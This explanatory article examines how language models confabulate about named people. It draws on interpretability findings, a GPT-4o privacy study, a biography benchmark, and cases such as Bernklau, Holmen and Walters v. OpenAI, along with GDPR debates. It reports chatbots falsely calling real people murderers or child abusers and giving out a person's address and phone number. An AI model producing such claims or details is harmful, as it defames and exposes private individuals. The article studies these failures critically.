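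Refusals can also be suppressed by mistake. Anthropic's researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model couldn't recall a specific paper. The model declined to answer the same question about a less famous researcher.

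If this explanation holds generally, the people most at risk of confabulation are those between the famous and the completely unknown. Brandreth could be one of them. Four hundred copies of her biography might make her name familiar, while her birthplace, Kendal, appears only once. A question about her birthplace could then switch off the refusal without retrieving "Kendal", and the model would answer "Liverpool" instead. A schoolfriend of hers whom no website mentions might be safer, because the model would still refuse to answer.

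Neither study varied how often a name appeared in training, so this remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by adding different numbers of copies of invented biographies to a corpus, as Wei and colleagues did, and then asking the trained model for a detail that the biographies leave out. If the hypothesis is right, the rate of invented answers should at first rise with the number of copies. The evidence from Claude is also limited, since Anthropic's researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

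The mechanism depends on a default refusal, which a model probably learns only after pretraining. This would fit Zucchet and colleagues' finding that small models without post-training gave confident answers about people who did not appear in their training data.

### What GPT-4o answers about ordinary people

Nearly all of these tests use people with a Wikipedia page. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested what models say about ordinary people, using LMP2, a browser tool that adapts Staufer's earlier ranking test to commercial chatbots. Of the 458 European Union residents who took part, 303 used the tool to see what GPT-4o produced about them and 155 only answered a survey.

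Each participant entered their full name, chose three details from a list of 50 and gave the true answers. The tool then sent GPT-4o unfinished sentences that ended with the first letters of the true answer, such as "Ottilie Brandreth's place of birth is Ke", and told it to output only the corrected last word. The tool also tried 20 random two-letter beginnings, each in up to five wordings, and looked for the answer that came up most often and with the highest probability. Participants judged whether the result was correct.

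About 45 per cent of GPT-4o's top answers were correct, but this varied greatly by detail.

| Detail | People who chose it | Correct | Information online, according to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% | 33% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
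| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |

Staufer and Morehouse report that GPT-4o reached at least 60 per cent accuracy on 11 of the 50 details. These include the number of people the participant has killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven of the eight who asked, and awards received, where the result was based on only three people. Most of the rest have few possible values or a very common one, which makes them easier to guess.

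The low score for occupation is the best evidence that GPT-4o was mostly guessing. Participants said that their occupation was online more often than their eye colour, yet GPT-4o was ten times as likely to get the eye colour right. Recalling web pages about these people would probably have produced the opposite result. The comparison is imperfect because the tool often shortened answers of several words to one, which could make a correct job title look wrong.

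Many of the clues came from people's names. Accuracy was 50.3 per cent for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4 per cent for those who thought it didn't. It differed little between common names (50.0 per cent) and rare ones (45.6 per cent). If the answers had come from recall of individuals, accuracy should have been higher for rare names, because fewer people share them.

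GPT-4o's accuracy was 60.8 per cent for details that participants had seen online or put there and 32.2 per cent for the others. This gap could also point to memory. However, sex and native language are easy to guess and often online, so the gap might appear even if GPT-4o had never been trained on a page about any participant.

GPT-4o also did relatively well on less common traits, such as blue eyes, and Staufer and Morehouse argue that naive guessing can't easily explain this. But the tool gave the model the first two letters of the true answer. For someone with blue eyes, some of the sentences ended in "bl", while the random beginnings in other sentences never consisted of two consonants. GPT-4o could therefore have produced "blue" from this hint alone. Repeating the test without the true beginnings would show how much they contributed.

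A full date of birth is a better test of memory because a random guess would be right less than once in 35,000 tries. For 100 famous people, GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave dates of birth with a precision of at least 83 per cent, so they must have learned those dates. For ordinary participants, GPT-4o was right in only two cases. The tool also tended to cut dates short, so even these two may be partial matches.

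In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) also tested eight models on 100 invented names. Most models were less confident about these than about famous people, as expected if models have a signal for familiar names, but some of their guesses were still confident. Many repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. The researchers interpret such answers as defaults that a model uses when it associates little or nothing with the name. Ministral 8B was the exception, with almost no confidence in any answer about the invented people, but it was also one of the two least accurate models on the famous ones.

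Participants considered only 4 per cent of GPT-4o's outputs to be privacy violations, but 72 per cent wanted the option to erase or correct what models generate about them. In the survey, people worried most about their phone number, their residence and their medical conditions. Only four people who used the tool were willing to check their phone number, and only nine a medical condition. GPT-4o got none of them right.

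## Reported cases of false claims about named people

Participants in the GPT-4o test considered few of its outputs harmful. Outside such tests, chatbots have falsely called people murderers, child abusers and embezzlers, and some of those people have gone to the press, a regulator or a court. Their accounts often include the exact prompt and answer, so we can examine whether a false claim looks like repeated text, a confused association or a guess.

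### A court reporter described as the criminal

Martin Bernklau, a journalist in Tübingen, Germany, reported on criminal trials for decades. In 2024 he entered his name and town into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see how it would present his articles. Copilot falsely described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and an undertaker who exploited grieving women, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*.

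heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that Copilot attributed to Martin Bernklau the crimes of defendants whose trials he had covered. One answer began with "a 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau" and went on to describe a confession and remorse in court. It reads like a newspaper's court report with the defendant's name replaced by the reporter's.

In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), the computing lecturer Simon Thorne attributes the error to Bernklau's name having appeared beside these crimes for years, which made words about them the most probable ones to follow it. This is plausible because a byline usually comes before the article, so a model can lower its training penalty by predicting words about crime after the name. Bernklau also wrote many different reports, and in the experiments with invented people, varied text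 tied details to a name much better than copies did. German newspapers often leave out defendants' names, so the reporter's may be the only full name on the page. Counting how often names and crimes appear together would not reveal the mistake, because it would also link the reporter to the crimes.

But Copilot also searches the web, and it may have made the mistake while processing what it found. Bernd Korz, the founder of the video-translation company alugha, told a German television programme that Copilot combines ChatGPT with results from Microsoft's Bing search engine. Copilot also supplied Bernklau's address, phone number and directions to his home, which look more like search results than text recalled from training. If Copilot retrieved his articles, the number of times his name appeared in training might not matter. Microsoft does not publish the training text, so outsiders can't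 count the articles, but they could ask the model the same question without search and ask it about other court reporters.

### An invented conviction with true family details

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been in the public eye, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The privacy organisation noyb (2025) quotes the answer in the complaint it filed for him with Norway's data protection authority. ChatGPT replied that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim, and that a court had sentenced Holmen to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder a third son. The story is false, and nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he does have three sons, Trondheim is his home town, and the age gap between the boys was about right.

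noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing that linked Holmen's name to a murder, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. That makes a mix-up with a namesake less likely and a confabulation more likely, perhaps because his name was familiar enough to suppress a refusal. People who aren't famous tend to appear in national news by name only when something terrible has happened. A model with no facts about a Norwegian might therefore produce a tragedy as its best guess, with the country's maximum sentence attached. This is conjecture, but it would explain the murder story without any training text about Holmen.

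The true details could come from the model's memory, earlier prompts or chance. noyb acknowledged to the BBC that Holmen had made other searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and that these searches could have influenced the answer (BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). noyb has not published the whole conversation.

A model could get personal details right by luck more easily than it seems. Suppose a guess at someone's home town is right one time in 25, and a guess that he has three sons is right one time in 50. If the guesses are independent, both would be right one time in 1,250. If a million people looked themselves up, about 800 would find both details correct, and the public would probably hear only from those whose answers were also horrifying.

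noyb says the false answer also appeared in other users' accounts but hasn't shared evidence of this. The Decoder could not reproduce it with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, though OpenAI had changed ChatGPT by then.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The American radio host Mark Walters brought what appears to be the first lawsuit alleging that a chatbot defamed someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), which is one party's account, describes the exchange step by step:

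1. Riehl pasted parts of the foundation's complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them correctly.
2. In a new conversation, he gave it only a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access.
3. He entered the link again. ChatGPT summarised an invented lawsuit in which an unnamed treasurer of the foundation had embezzled money.
4. He entered the link a third time, and ChatGPT named the defendant as Mark Walters.

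The accusation was false, as Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer. Walters also calls the lawsuit nonexistent in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*.

The version of ChatGPT that Riehl used had no search, so search can't explain this error. The weights couldn't contain the real complaint either, because the foundation filed it long after the model's 2021 knowledge cutoff. But the link included the foundation's web address and the word "Complaint", which was enough for the model to invent a lawsuit involving the foundation. The model may have produced Walters's name because he was a spokesman for the foundation. If so, it connected the right man with the right organisation but made up the relationship between them.

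The next day, Riehl and Walters re-entered the original prompts word for word, and the model did not repeat the accusation. The log therefore shows that the model could make the accusation, but not how often it would.

On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated warnings, would not have taken the answer as fact. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had conceded that he suffered no actual damages. She rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make errors is negligent in itself. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the order in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

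None of these grounds depended on what the model had stored. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to offer much guidance. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, argues that the first ground may become harder to sustain as people trust chatbots more. Riehl had also known Walters for more than ten years and had access to the real complaint. Someone who asked a chatbot about Brandreth before hiring her would have much less to check the answer against.

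### One biography from 33 models

Journalists select the worst answers to report, but *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) also counts harmless ones. Since April 2025, Martin Monperrus, a software researcher in Sweden, has sent new models the request "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the errors himself. He uses the developers' programming interfaces instead of their chatbot websites and, where possible, settings that remove randomness. By February 2026 his ranking covered 33 models, 13 of which had made no false statements.

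Newer models did not always do better than older ones from the same developer:

| Developer | False statements about Monperrus |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 0; GPT-5.1: 2; GPT-5.2: 0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 1; Gemini 3 Pro: 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 0; Claude Opus 4: 2; Claude Opus 4.5: 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3: 4; Grok 4: 9 |

The errors that Monperrus describes are unlike the accusations against Bernklau or Holmen. Models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008, gave him awards he hasn't won and credited him with other people's software, including a tool that only his former students had built. One called his program Astor "AstOrGen". These mistakes suggest that the models had learned his field and some of his associations but guessed specific details. Two OpenAI models gave his birth year, which is harder to infer, as 1978, although he was born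 in 1981.

Another model, Qwen3-235B, replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepts this as correct but counts it as a different kind of failure, because the model gave no biography. For a private person, that reply may well be the better answer.

As with FActScore, a model can score well on this count by writing little, because Monperrus counts errors without dividing them by the number of facts. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest answer and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest, about eight times as long, and made at least ten. The count also uses only one answer per model, so it doesn't measure how much a model's answers vary.

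Monperrus's results are better evidence about people like Brandreth, who have a modest public record, than about people with almost none. He argues that the test represents queries about average people because he isn't widely known, but a researcher whose name appears on papers and software probably has far more text online than Holmen did.

### Whether a model contains personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, gives people rights to see, correct and erase personal data about them. If a model's weights contain personal data, these rights may apply to the model as well as the text used to train it. Regulators have disagreed about whether weights contain personal data, as Staufer explains. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark held that language models learn statistical relationships between tokens and do not store personal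 data in their weights. But in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". Developers must therefore assess whether someone could extract personal data by means reasonably likely to be used.

The Board's test depends on evidence about copies of the text and the prompts used to extract it. In the *Hubble* experiments, someone with most of a page could extract far more than someone with only a name. A regulator has to decide which of them is reasonably likely to try.

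In the brief *LLMs Are Not Databases*, the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, argues against treating models as stores of personal records. It describes memorisation as rare and conditional, citing, for example, an experiment on GPT-2 in which researchers confirmed 604 word-for-word extractions among more than 600,000 outputs, about 0.1 per cent. It also says that models are unlikely to reproduce one-off details about private individuals, and that an invented claim is not evidence of a leak.

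Much of this agrees with the experiments on copying. But the 0.1 per cent figure is a minimum, because the researchers ranked the outputs and checked only the most promising. It is also an average over outputs, most of which have nothing to do with any given person. Someone whose biography is on 400 websites faces a much higher risk than that average.

Rates of word-for-word copying also don't measure fact recall. ICLE accepts that verbatim reproduction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a privacy risk, and treats answers that mix true details with false claims as closer to defamation or inaccuracy. Holmen's complaint likewise relies on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, so it does not need to show that the murder story came from training text.

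### What developers offered

After a data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations against Bernklau disappeared from Copilot's answers for about three days, then returned. This suggests that Microsoft had hidden the answers without removing their cause. Microsoft later added a fixed reply saying that the accusations were false, as Nieman Lab reports. The company also pointed to its terms of use, which disclaim liability for Copilot's answers. Prosecutors in Tübingen declined to bring charges because no real person had written the accusations.

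Holmen received a template reply when he complained to OpenAI. In an earlier case about a public figure's wrong date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it could not correct the data but could block it on certain prompts (noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025)). According to heise, OpenAI says such a block would affect everything about the person, not only the false claim. Blocking Bernklau this way would hide his journalism along with the accusations. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik has also filed a complaint that OpenAI mishandled his requests to see and correct his data.

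OpenAI says web search has since made ChatGPT more accurate. Noyb confirms that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but objects that the false information may remain in the model, where the GDPR would still apply to it. Noyb has asked the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and order the company to delete the false output and fine-tune the model until its answers about Holmen are accurate. Fine-tuning could damage the model's recall of other people, as it did in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment.

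Search engines can remove information about a person more easily than language models can. Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from its results, and it can drop an address from its index without changing anything else. Staufer points out that a language model has no such entries to delete. Unlearning methods need a list of what to remove, which few people could supply about themselves, and determined users can often recover the information afterwards.

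Erasure might help Bernklau if the association came from his bylines, but Thorne notes that breaking it permanently would mean removing his name from his own articles. If the story about Holmen was a guess, there is no article to remove, and it would be more useful to make the model answer that it doesn't know who he is.
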